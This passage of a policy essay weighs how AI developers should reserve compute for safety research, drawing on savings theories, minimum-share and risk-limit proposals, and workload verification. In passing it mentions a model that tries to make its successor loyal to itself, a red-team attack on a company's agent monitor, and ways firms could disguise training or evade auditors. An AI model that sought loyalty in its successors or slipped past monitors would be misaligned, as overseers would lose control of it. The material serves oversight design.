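The falling schedule gives more protection for most of the period and uses about a third less compute. This assumes, as Gan does, that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. In the square-root version described earlier, the rising schedule is still behind after a year but finishes ahead, at 8.7 against 10.5.

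Rawls's reason for asking little of poor generations also doesn't apply to a large AI developer. The developer has fewer chips at the start of the period than it will have later, but it can give some up without anyone going hungry.

### Savers who live to benefit

In Rawls's theory, a generation saves partly for people it will never meet, whereas in AI development most of those who give something up will still be alive when the benefit arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 93 million over the 18 months of Gan's takeoff period. That is a little over 1 percent of the world's population, so nearly 99 percent of the people alive at the beginning will be alive at the end unless there is a catastrophe.

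A customer who loses some service in March and is safer in December benefits from their own sacrifice, so they are more like someone buying insurance than a generation building schools for its grandchildren. Prudence can justify that sacrifice without a veil of ignorance. This also mostly removes the old problem of a first generation that makes sacrifices and gets nothing back.

The remaining question is about fairness among people who are alive at the same time. Customers and shareholders pay for most of a set-aside, while the lower risk also benefits people who have never used the product. If the developer sets nothing aside, those people bear a risk they didn't choose. Gabriel's demand for public justification addresses this more directly than a savings rule does.

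The interests of people now alive don't always favour caution. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success would give them only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. When Bostrom allows for safety improving during a delay, the best delay is typically no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

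Bostrom wrote in a comment on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a better one. Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. At 58, he thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his own chances of reaching 65. So two people who care about those now alive can disagree sharply about speed. Taking the set-aside from customers avoids much of this dispute, because in Gan's model it doesn't delay any capability.

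### A company among rivals

As Picchio points out, Rawls distinguished justice within associations from justice in the basic structure of a whole society, and he wrote the savings principle for the basic structure. A society can tax its members and owes them a say in the result, whereas a developer can neither tax the public nor give it that say. Nobody elected the developer's managers to decide how much risk other people should bear. The principle therefore applies more naturally to a government that makes rules for developers than to any one developer. Gabriel's argument only partly closes this gap, because it covers the use of AI in public institutions, not how a company allocates its chips.

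A further difficulty is that Rawls's principle describes a fair share when everyone complies, and gives little guidance to a developer whose rivals do not. The people behind Rawls's veil assume that every generation will follow the principle they choose, and no generation can overtake the one before it. A developer that follows the principle alone can lose its lead. Suppose it moves 10 units from capability research to safety research while a rival moves none. The next dangerous model may then come from the rival, without the safeguards that the 10 units produced. If the developer publishes its research, some of the benefit survives, but its monitoring protects only its own models.

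In *System of Justice as an Intergenerational Asset*, Keiichiro Kobayashi, an economist at the Japanese research institute RIETI, doubts that even a whole society would comply. He wrote the essay for a series on AI and society, but his examples are government debt and global warming. He argues that just savings are "time inconsistent", meaning that people would agree to them behind the veil, then break the agreement once they knew which generation they belonged to, because those who would object have not been born. An agreement to help the living poor is harder to break, since many voters fear becoming poor themselves.

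On this reasoning, a developer should find it harder to abandon a set-aside than a society does to abandon its savings, because most of the people the set-aside protects are alive and can object. But they can only object to what they know about, so a company can avoid their objections through secrecy, much as a generation avoids objections from people who don't exist yet. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, ran short of compute for months before the public heard of it.

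Choosing a savings rate also means assuming that someone will be there to receive the savings. Parents who save 8 percent instead of 10 leave their children somewhat poorer, but a developer that devotes 8 percent to safety instead of 10 may run slightly more risk or may miss the one flaw that leads to catastrophe. The risk also depends on when the safety work is done. Both schedules in the table above average 10 percent over the 18 months, yet after six months a model built under the rising schedule would be over a fifth more dangerous than the same model under the falling one.

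### How growth pulls Ramsey's rule two ways

In Gan's model, the units given to customers correspond to consumption in the growth models, and capability and safety research together correspond to Ramsey's saving. With an aversion to inequality, *n*, of 2 and no time preference, the simple formula gives a recommended saving rate of 50 percent. The developer in the example already puts 55 units into research, so following the formula would mean moving 5 of them to customers. The formula doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 50 between capability and safety.

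That division matters because fast growth affects the two kinds of research differently. If AI triples people's consumption within a year and *n* is 2, one more unit of consumption next year is worth only a ninth as much as one today. An investment that merely makes people richer next year would then have to return nine units for each unit they give up to break even, so growth on this scale is a strong reason to save less.

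Now suppose an investment keeps people alive. In the earlier value-of-life example, a year of life was worth 4 years of consumption. By the same formula, a year at triple the consumption is worth about 4.7 years of today's consumption. If a set-aside raises the chance of living through 30 such years by one percentage point, each person gains the equivalent of 1.4 years of today's consumption, compared with 1.2 without growth. Growth therefore raises the value of keeping later people alive by a sixth, even though it cuts the value of making them richer by almost nine tenths.

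Jones likewise notes that if AI speeds up growth, people's remaining lives would be worth more than his baseline assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that society is significantly underinvesting in AI safety even with logarithmic utility (*n* = 1), one of the paper's more conservative cases.

Together, these effects favour moving investment from capability research to safety research more than they favour investing less overall. But the argument depends on growth, and much of that growth comes from capability research. If the developer cut that research heavily, later people would be less rich, and there would again be more reason to make them richer.

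A risk that nobody can reduce has the opposite effect on saving. It enters Ramsey's formula in the same way as time preference, since people who may not be alive next year have less reason to save for it. If investment returns 50 percent a year and there is a fixed hazard of 20 percent a year, the best saving rate falls from 50 to 30 percent:

(0.5 − 0.2) / (2 × 0.5) = 0.3

The developer would then give customers 70 units while they were still there to use them. This would be bad advice if some of the saving could have prevented the catastrophe. If spending can reduce the risk, the developer needs Jones's condition for the best safety budget, which depends on how well the spending works.

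The effect of time preference can also change direction. In Ramsey's formula, impatient people save less for later, but in Bostrom's basic model they wait longer before launching superintelligence, because the centuries of life they might gain count for less while the danger of dying soon still counts almost in full. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, impatience can favour launching earlier. So a government that adopted a discount rate from ordinary public investment couldn't assume that the rate would make AI policy less cautious.

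### Investing part of each capability gain

By analogy with Hartwick's rule, a developer would invest the benefit of each new model in oversight before using it for anything else.

Suppose the developer finishes a model whose quality, by Gan's measure, is 25 percent higher. The developer can then give its customers the same value with 36 units of compute instead of 45. A strict version of the rule would require the developer to move all 9 freed units to safety, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14 percent. Customers would be no worse off than before the release, just as consumption stays constant in Hartwick's result. By Gan's formula, safety learning would run about a third faster.

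The strict version soon becomes too demanding. Gan assumes that model quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. If the fleet stayed the same size, customers would end up with 4.5 units and never benefit from a better model. The developer could instead invest just a third of each gain, or 3 units in this case, but Hartwick's rule gives no basis for choosing between a third and the whole. It requires people to invest all the rent because their resource is running out.

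Using a model doesn't deplete its capability the way burning oil depletes a reserve. A model that has answered a million questions can answer the next one just as well. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, raises a similar doubt about funds that would hold AI wealth for the public, because Norway's fund began with oil, whereas the value of AI depends on companies continuing to innovate.

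Leahey takes the other side in *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource*, arguing that AI companies mine human knowledge, which people own collectively, and that states should tax them and invest the money for the long term, as some do with oil. But training a model on a book doesn't use up the book, so his argument supports sharing the proceeds better than it supports replacing a lost resource.

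A new model may also use up the value of existing safeguards. A test that exposed deception in the last model might miss it in the next. The developer would then have to invest enough to restore the lost protection, but this amount has no fixed relation to what customers gained from the model. New tests might take 2 units or 40 for the same gain. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, no later investment can replace what they have lost, so the rule's assumption about substitution fails in the most important case.

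Countries with oil also have to decide when to spend a windfall. In *Guidelines for Exploiting Natural Resource Wealth*, van der Ploeg argues for an investment fund that holds part of the money until the country is ready to absorb it. A small safety team might also struggle to absorb 9 extra units of compute. Since the developer can't store chip time, it would have to give the team money or a claim on later compute, and let customers use the chips until the team had grown.

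### One developer under the three rules

The table sets out what each rule recommends for the developer in the example, before its fleet grows.

| Rule | What it recommends | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Raise the safety share above 5% as the fleet grows. Once outsiders can check models reliably and halt a release, pay only for upkeep. | The exact shares, when safeguards count as secure, and whether customers or capability research should give up the compute |
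| Ramsey's formula, no risk | Put 50 units into research and 50 into customer services. | How to divide research between capability and safety |
| Ramsey's formula, a 20% yearly risk that nobody can reduce | Put 30 units into research and 70 into customer services. | The same division, and what to do if the risk can in fact be reduced |
| Ramsey's aim, a risk that spending can reduce | Add safety compute until the last unit removes no more expected loss than it costs. | How far safety compute lowers the risk |
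| Hartwick, by analogy | Move up to 9 units from customers to safety when the new model arrives, for a safety share of up to 14%. | How much of the gain to invest, and whether 14% is enough |

Rawls's principle suits the purpose of a set-aside best, but it gives no number. Hartwick's rule is the only one that gives a number for safety research, but it relies on the loosest analogy. A developer that announced a 14 percent share on these grounds would still be choosing an arbitrary figure.

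### People not yet born

Savings principles apply most directly to people who will be born after today's decisions. These people can't buy insurance for themselves, object to a broken promise or repay anyone who protected them. A catastrophe could also take away the institutions that Rawls wanted each generation to pass on. If AI systems escaped human control and people survived, later generations might be rich but have no institutions for governing themselves.

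The size of a set-aside depends partly on how much weight future generations receive. Jones adds a term for their welfare to the value of the lives of people now alive, and counting even one future generation nearly doubles the spending he recommends. He acknowledges that choosing the right value for this term raises difficult philosophical questions.

One difficulty is that the choice affects who will be born. Mogensen points out that changing the saving rate changes when people have children and with whom. After enough generations, two policies might produce populations with nobody in common. Pausing AI development or changing how fast AI transforms the economy would probably have the same effect. Someone born into a badly governed world in 2150 then couldn't say that a larger set-aside would have made her better off, because under that policy she would never have existed.

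Mogensen's use of evidential decision theory offers a way round this. The people behind the veil already know that they exist, so no choice of principle can make them more or less confident of it. They can ignore that their existence depended on what earlier people did, and ask only which principle would be the best news about the world they live in. They would then have reason to favour a principle under which their predecessors protected the institutions they inherited.

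Extinction is a harder case because it leaves no later generation to inherit anything. It resembles Gustafsson's example of a first generation with no descendants. Mogensen's reply to that example gives people behind the veil a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend on preventing it. Ramsey's approach values all the later lives that extinction would prevent, but this brings back the heavy demands that Rawls wanted to avoid.

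When the aim is to protect people not yet born, Rawls's principle may be more useful for dividing a set-aside than for deciding its size. Monitoring this year's agents mainly protects people alive this year, although it also protects later generations if it prevents a permanent catastrophe. Safety knowledge that still works on later models and an oversight body with legal powers and trained staff can both outlast the developer that paid for them. A developer or government that followed the principle would reserve part of the set-aside for these, even in months when monitoring could use all of it.

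## Making a set-aside binding: minimum shares and risk limits

A developer that chooses a safety share can drop it when a rival pulls ahead, and nobody outside the company may notice. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four ways the US government could take that choice away: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute, a limit on which models may do AI research, and a limit on risk. The group developed the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, and work towards the risk limit, which is the hardest. It would use either the minimum share of compute for customers or the limit on research models, but not both.

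### A pause enforced through customers

The government could stop companies from improving their models by requiring them to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would only have to check whether anything else was running, so the government could impose such a pause with little preparation.

A company could prepare for the pause by generating and storing training data beforehand. During the pause, its engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, which would give the company a faster start afterwards.

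The rule would also leave no compute for safety research. If, as Gan assumes, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, a developer would learn about safety at half its usual pace during the pause. AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research, and the pause would lose its main advantage. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap.

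### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the second proposal, a developer would give at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety groups. The remaining 5 percent could go to capability research.

This would be a drastic change for Anthropic. Serving paying and free users accounted for at most about 34 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and safety research for roughly 4 percent. The company would have to double the share for users and raise the share for safety research sixfold.

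As a rough estimate from Gan's formulas, if a developer kept to these shares from the start of the takeoff period, the period would last about 33 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 12 percent. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. With that assumption, the figures would be about 28 months and about 19 percent. Both results depend on Gan's high estimate of how productive safety research is.

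Auditors inside the company would check the shares. A developer could get around the customer minimum by selling compute to a friendly firm that used it to generate training data and sent the data back, or by training new models on records of its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would have companies agree to do neither. The group thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule if the penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer to have auditors as well.

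The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' unreleased models and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast. These measurements would help catch some evasion that auditors missed, because a developer secretly training stronger models would have to hide the models as well as the training.

### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require the developer to publish everything it does with its safety compute. Auditors would then check whether the work had been published instead of judging its purpose.

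Publishing the results of work done on safety compute removes much of the reason to use that compute for capability research. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and gives a developer a $30 million advantage if rivals don't know the result. If publication lets rivals copy the result, cutting the advantage to $5 million, the developer loses money by running the experiment on its safety compute. Outsiders could also see whether a developer had passed off ordinary product work as safety research.

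The incentive is weaker if a developer can use a result before its rivals do, or if the published version leaves out practical details the rivals need. Publication also spreads any capability gains from honest safety research to every competitor, including foreign ones, which could speed up the whole field more than keeping the results private would.

Openness may make the research less useful. A developer that has to publish its code won't want to run safety experiments on its newest production systems, because competitors would learn how those systems work. It may study older or simpler models instead, and the findings may not apply to the models that matter most.

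AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which developers would publish all results and most code, with exceptions approved in advance for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress in capability was published.

The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government could use this trial to adjust the publication rules, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent once the work was advancing safety without advancing capabilities much. A 5 percent minimum would require little additional compute from Anthropic, but the company would have to publish work it can now keep private.

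Alternatively, the group suggests letting developers keep safety research private while auditors verify its purpose and estimate how much its results would improve the company's main models. The government would adjust the minimum based on that estimate. This would allow research on the newest systems, but it would again require the judgments that publication is meant to avoid.

### Older models for AI research

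The third proposal would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could sell newer models immediately. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait works on the same principle.

In Gan's scenario, stronger models make research up to ten times as productive. A developer that went at full speed until month 9 and then switched to a nine-month-old model would continue at about two thirds of its previous pace. Switching at month 15 would cut its pace to 40 percent, and switching at the end of the period would cut it to 15 percent. The lag therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development may accept the rule because they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

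Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Without an exemption, safety researchers would also have to work with older models, so the developer could not set a new capability gain aside for them.

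A company might also dispute when training ended. It could declare a model finished in January, keep improving it until June and call the work maintenance, then use the June version for research in October. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised this problem and worried that companies would build up capabilities without learning how well their alignment methods worked in practice. Selling the new models would provide some of that experience, but customers would mostly use them for other tasks.

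### The arithmetic of a monthly risk limit

The other three proposals restrict what a developer does, in the hope that this makes a catastrophe less likely. AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit the risk directly. Several outside organisations with the same access as employees would estimate the probability that a company's operations will lead to an irreversible AI takeover during a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit.

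The group's example limit is about 1 percent a month. It comes from the judgment, described earlier, that strict limits could reduce the total risk to around 40 percent. That leaves a 60 percent chance of getting through the period safely. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, so if each carries the same risk *r*:

(1 − r)^54 = 0.60, which gives r = 0.94%

The period would last 18 months only if companies worked at full speed, and a risk limit would probably slow them down. If the period took 30 months, a limit of 1 percent a month for each company would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit of 0.57 percent. The same limit would be needed for five companies over 18 months, so the government would have to revise the limit as companies entered the race or slowed down. The government might also allow above-average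 risk in later months, when AI Futures Project expects the danger to be greater.

Even 1 percent a month is a very high risk. As the group points out, the US aviation regulator limits the risk of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and the accident in question could kill everyone.

A risk limit would reward precautions that a minimum compute share doesn't. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. Withdrawing the model gains the company nothing under a minimum share, but under a risk limit it lowers the company's estimated risk and may allow other work to continue. The company could also lower its estimated risk by using more of its compute for monitoring, or by choosing a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can follow.

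But a company could meet a risk limit every month and still neglect research that would only help with later models, a weakness AI Futures Project acknowledges. A risk limit would therefore not replace a minimum share for long-term safety research.

The assessors would also have to estimate probabilities that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. METR's reviews of AI companies don't include such estimates. Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If the definition requires a billion deaths, governments may have lost the power to respond long before it is met. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to shut down the company's data centres, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

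### Redirecting resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would wait for stronger evidence of danger before asking companies to redirect resources. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work.

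These resources could go to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or preparing society for them, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The policy could therefore send all the freed compute to customers and none to safety research.

Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them:

- models improving faster than a set rate
- an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption
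- an AI system designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make with cheap equipment
- one or more incidents in which misaligned models cause a set amount of harm

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines in advance, including guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and safety. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources but wouldn't automatically have to.

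Fist and colleagues want early policies to target only serious and irreversible harms, to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and to have few downsides if the danger never appears. They also do not want these policies to put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create powers that officials could easily misuse. A threshold meets these conditions better than an immediate 25 percent minimum. It may also be easier to agree on, because someone who believes AI will never improve that fast has little reason to object.

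The disadvantage is that safety research and new institutions would start late, when less of the danger can still be prevented. A threshold based on damage would be especially late, because the damage would already have happened. AI Futures Project proposes starting with a pilot safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, partly to avoid this problem. A government could combine both approaches by requiring a small share immediately and a larger one once a threshold is crossed.

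### Fixing a share before knowing what works

A legislator who writes a minimum share into law has to choose the number before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters by comparing 13 possible futures. In some, safety research is much less productive than in his baseline, or its results give less protection as models get stronger. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff period, or safety research also advances capability.

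The regulator in this exercise chooses one constant split of compute for all 13 cases. For each case, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under that split with the probability under the constant split a regulator would choose if they knew that case was true. The difference is the regulator's "regret", and Gan looks for the split with the smallest maximum regret.

The best fixed split gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers if customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of their services and can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. In the ten cases without capability spillover, no other split he tested does better. Across the larger service budgets and the case in which customers can't use the freed compute, the maximum regret without spillover is only 0.28 percentage points.

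The risk can be high even though these differences are small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is about 97 percent with the fixed split. Knowing the productivity in advance wouldn't help, because the regulator would choose the same shares.

Capability spillover raises the maximum regret to 5.9 percentage points. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. Better models then reach customers sooner, so customers lose less service than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this could have taken more compute for safety and stayed within the same budget.

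In the simplest spillover case, the fixed split leaves a 58.7 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 58.1 percent in the baseline, so the spillover itself adds only about half a percentage point. Most of the regret arises because a better-informed regulator could have reduced the risk to 53.2 percent.

This suggests that a government can set a first minimum before it knows how productive safety research is, but should quickly start measuring how much that research advances capability. Published results and the auditors' estimates that AI Futures Project proposes could both help. Gan tests only constant shares and again assumes that the developer obeys.

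### What outsiders can observe

Fist and colleagues think the US government could enforce limits on domestic companies today, without new technology, because companies would fear prosecution. Chan and colleagues point out that developers probably already keep detailed records of their compute to control costs and plan large training runs. Sorting those records into categories is harder. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it plans and assesses its compute as a whole, not workload by workload, so auditors might have to reconstruct how it used its chips.

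Outsiders can learn something about how chips are being used from their physical behaviour. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models the classifier had not seen before. Gargiulo also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, but says that these were not a full test against someone determined to cheat.

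*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a similar method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The researchers recorded the current a chip drew while it was idle or running a model, then looked for anything that didn't match. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the researchers made the first recording, the method could later miss hidden training without any warning.

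These are tests of chips in isolation, but a data centre runs many workloads at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated power readings to study how to find one large training run among smaller ones, and what it would cost an operator to hide it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation could be consistent with a power reading, and notes that nobody has yet established how well such measurements work against an operator trying to evade them.

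Inspectors could also limit communication between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections only inside each group. This would make large training runs difficult without requiring inspectors to see any code, but it would do less to stop small experiments.

Minimum shares require finer distinctions than these methods can make. An AI agent doing research inside the company and a customer's chatbot both run finished models, so their power readings may look much the same. Auditors would need billing and network records to tell them apart, and still more information to judge what the research was for. Fist and colleagues warn that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if it made models more aligned may be impossible to verify even in principle.

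| What the auditor needs to know | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the developer has | Chip purchases, power supply, satellite images | The developer may use chips it hasn't declared |
| Whether the chips are training or running a model | Power readings, cloud providers' records | Few tests against deliberate disguise |
| Whether a model is serving customers or the company's own agents | Billing and network records, interviews with staff | An outside firm may pass the results back |
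| Whether research serves safety or capability | Code, results, interviews with staff | The answer depends on judgment, and much work serves both |

Two other methods could reduce how much confidential information auditors see. Auditors could rerun a small random sample of the developer's computing jobs and check the results against its records. Or a trusted AI system could inspect the records, report only whether the developer had broken the rule, and then have its memory erased. Fist and colleagues say that none of the new verification technologies is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on them.

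### Legal authority and access

One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that no existing federal statute explicitly covers compute allocation. The government might invoke emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industrial production. But the reader noted that the Supreme Court had recently rejected the use of emergency powers for peacetime tariffs, and that Congress designed the Act to increase production, not restrict it. A new law and its regulations could take four to six years, by which time AI might already have automated software engineering.

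Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that officials had already pressured AI companies without a specific law. Such pressure is a weak basis for a lasting rule, because companies could challenge it in court and the next administration could drop it. Drafting a bill now would be better, so that Congress can act quickly after a serious incident. AI Futures Project also thinks that state laws or agreements between companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

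Auditors can also depend on a developer's permission. METR, for example, has had employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allowed it. A developer could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then withdraw access when an audit could stop a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right to access that banks can't refuse, and a law on compute shares could give AI auditors the same right.

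### Foreign competition and sudden acceleration

A minimum share that binds only US companies could help Chinese developers catch up. AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so slower US progress would leave less to copy. If China came close to taking the lead, the US government could relax the rule.

That reply works better for short delays than for long ones. By the estimate above, keeping capability research at 5 percent throughout the takeoff period would delay the final stage by 10 to 15 months. The group thinks China would need a year to catch up, so the delay would use up most or all of that lead. The government would probably have to raise the capability share before the end of the period or reach an agreement with China.

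Relaxing the rule would also be dangerous, because capabilities could then advance suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that under AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, unused compute and untried algorithms would pile up, so anyone who broke the agreement could advance extremely fast. A domestic minimum has a milder version of this problem. By Gan's formula, a developer that raised capability research from 5 back to 50 percent of its compute would immediately more than triple its pace. AI Futures Project considers this less important for domestic rules because they would last less time. A government could also reduce the problem by raising the capability share in steps.

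### Pressure on the assessors

Developers would have a strong incentive to persuade assessors that their models were safe. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5, 1 and 3 percent. The average is 1.5 percent, which breaks a 1 percent limit. If the company persuades only the most worried assessor to halve the estimate, the average falls to 1 percent and the company can continue. Using the middle estimate would make it harder for one assessor to change the result, but it would also ignore an assessor who might have noticed a real danger.

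Officials could also apply pressure by favouring assessors who were harsh on a company the officials disliked. AI Futures Project accepts that a risk limit is more open to such abuse than a compute share. A share applies equally to every company, and an official who ignored a violation would find it harder to defend that as a matter of judgment. This is a good reason to begin with shares and use risk estimates only as a supplement until assessors have shown they can resist pressure, which depends partly on who pays them.

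### What the laws of 2026 require

No US law in force in 2026 appears to require an AI developer to reserve a share of its compute or research for safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally. According to Fist and colleagues, US law requires companies to disclose almost nothing publicly about how they divide their compute.

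The federal proposals focus on testing and reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In September, senators were discussing whether to require developers to take reasonable precautions and to let the government send in auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules because existing powers were adequate.

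Anthropic has also given Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require testing, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law firm's summary doesn't mention a minimum share for safety.

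The closest proposal to a binding set-aside is California State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report it publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The report doesn't give the percentage or say whether it would apply to money, staff or compute. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation, so a federal law like it might leave California's minimum share in place but weaken the state's power to check compliance.

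## Paying for oversight bodies outside the developer

Becker's bill would require independent verification. The money for it can come from taxpayers, a compulsory charge on developers, the developer under examination, or donors. A company with chips can also give compute. The table shows who controls each source and what can happen to it after an unwelcome finding.

| Source | Who controls it | After an unwelcome finding |
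|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | The developer can't cut the money, but the government can |
| Levy on developers or tax on chips | A public agency, under rules set by law | Developers still owe the money but can lobby for a lower rate |
| Audit paid for by the developer | The developer | It can hire another auditor next time |
| Donated compute | The donor | The donor can let the gift lapse or restrict its use |
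| Philanthropy | Foundations and individual donors | The developer can't cut the money but can withdraw access |

### What money can buy

To test a model before scaled deployment, an outside body needs skilled staff, compute, access early enough for the results to matter, and freedom to publish them. Funding can cover the staff and compute, but early access and freedom to publish depend on the developer's permission or on law, so a well-funded body can still be unable to do its job.

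Evaluators have to compete for staff with the companies they examine. Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and can outbid almost any non-profit. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), a team of 50 costs $25 million a year, excluding the cost of running tests.

Buying its own chips usually doesn't let an outside evaluator test the leading US models, because these mostly run on systems that their developers control. The evaluator needs the developer to grant access, and often to supply free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. Models that anyone can download are easier to examine. METR's *Featured Research* marks its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

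Outside reviewers also need enough time. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would end before a review of that length was finished.

An evaluator that holds details of unreleased models also has to protect those details. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a small non-profit may struggle to defend against the kind of attacker that large developers worry about.

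Financial independence doesn't guarantee freedom to publish. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

### Public budgets

In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Neither figure is a measure of current spending, and the British one was not a yearly budget.

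Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the 2024 amount, and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The $84 million would equal about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

A fixed oversight budget shrinks quickly relative to compute when compute grows, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge did. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled again in a year and CAISI's budget stayed at $84 million, that budget would fall to about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's spending. Testing doesn't have to grow as fast as the fleet, but a body that must examine more models and internal agents each year will need a growing budget.

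Developers can't cut a public institute's funding over a result they dislike, but the government can, and it may have its own reasons to dislike one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that President Trump disagreed with the call for developers to slow down. An American institute that found a slowdown necessary would have to ask people who had rejected the idea for its next budget. A budget fixed for several years would give it some protection.

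Governments can also pay outside groups. METR lists the UK institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Fist and colleagues suggest that philanthropists fund prize competitions for developing verification methods, which CAISI would run.

### A levy on developers or a tax on chips

A levy on compute spending would tie the overseer's budget to the activity that makes oversight necessary. At 0.2 percent, Anthropic alone would pay about $80 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's recommended budget. If its spending quadrupled, so would its payment. The amount a developer owed would not depend on what the overseer concluded about its safeguards.

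One precedent is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator that pays for its examiners largely with charges on the banks it supervises. A body funded this way can become too attached to the industry that supports it. Developers could also press legislators to reduce the rate they are charged after a harsh report, and legislators could spend the money on something else. Fixing the rate and putting the income into a protected fund would make both harder.

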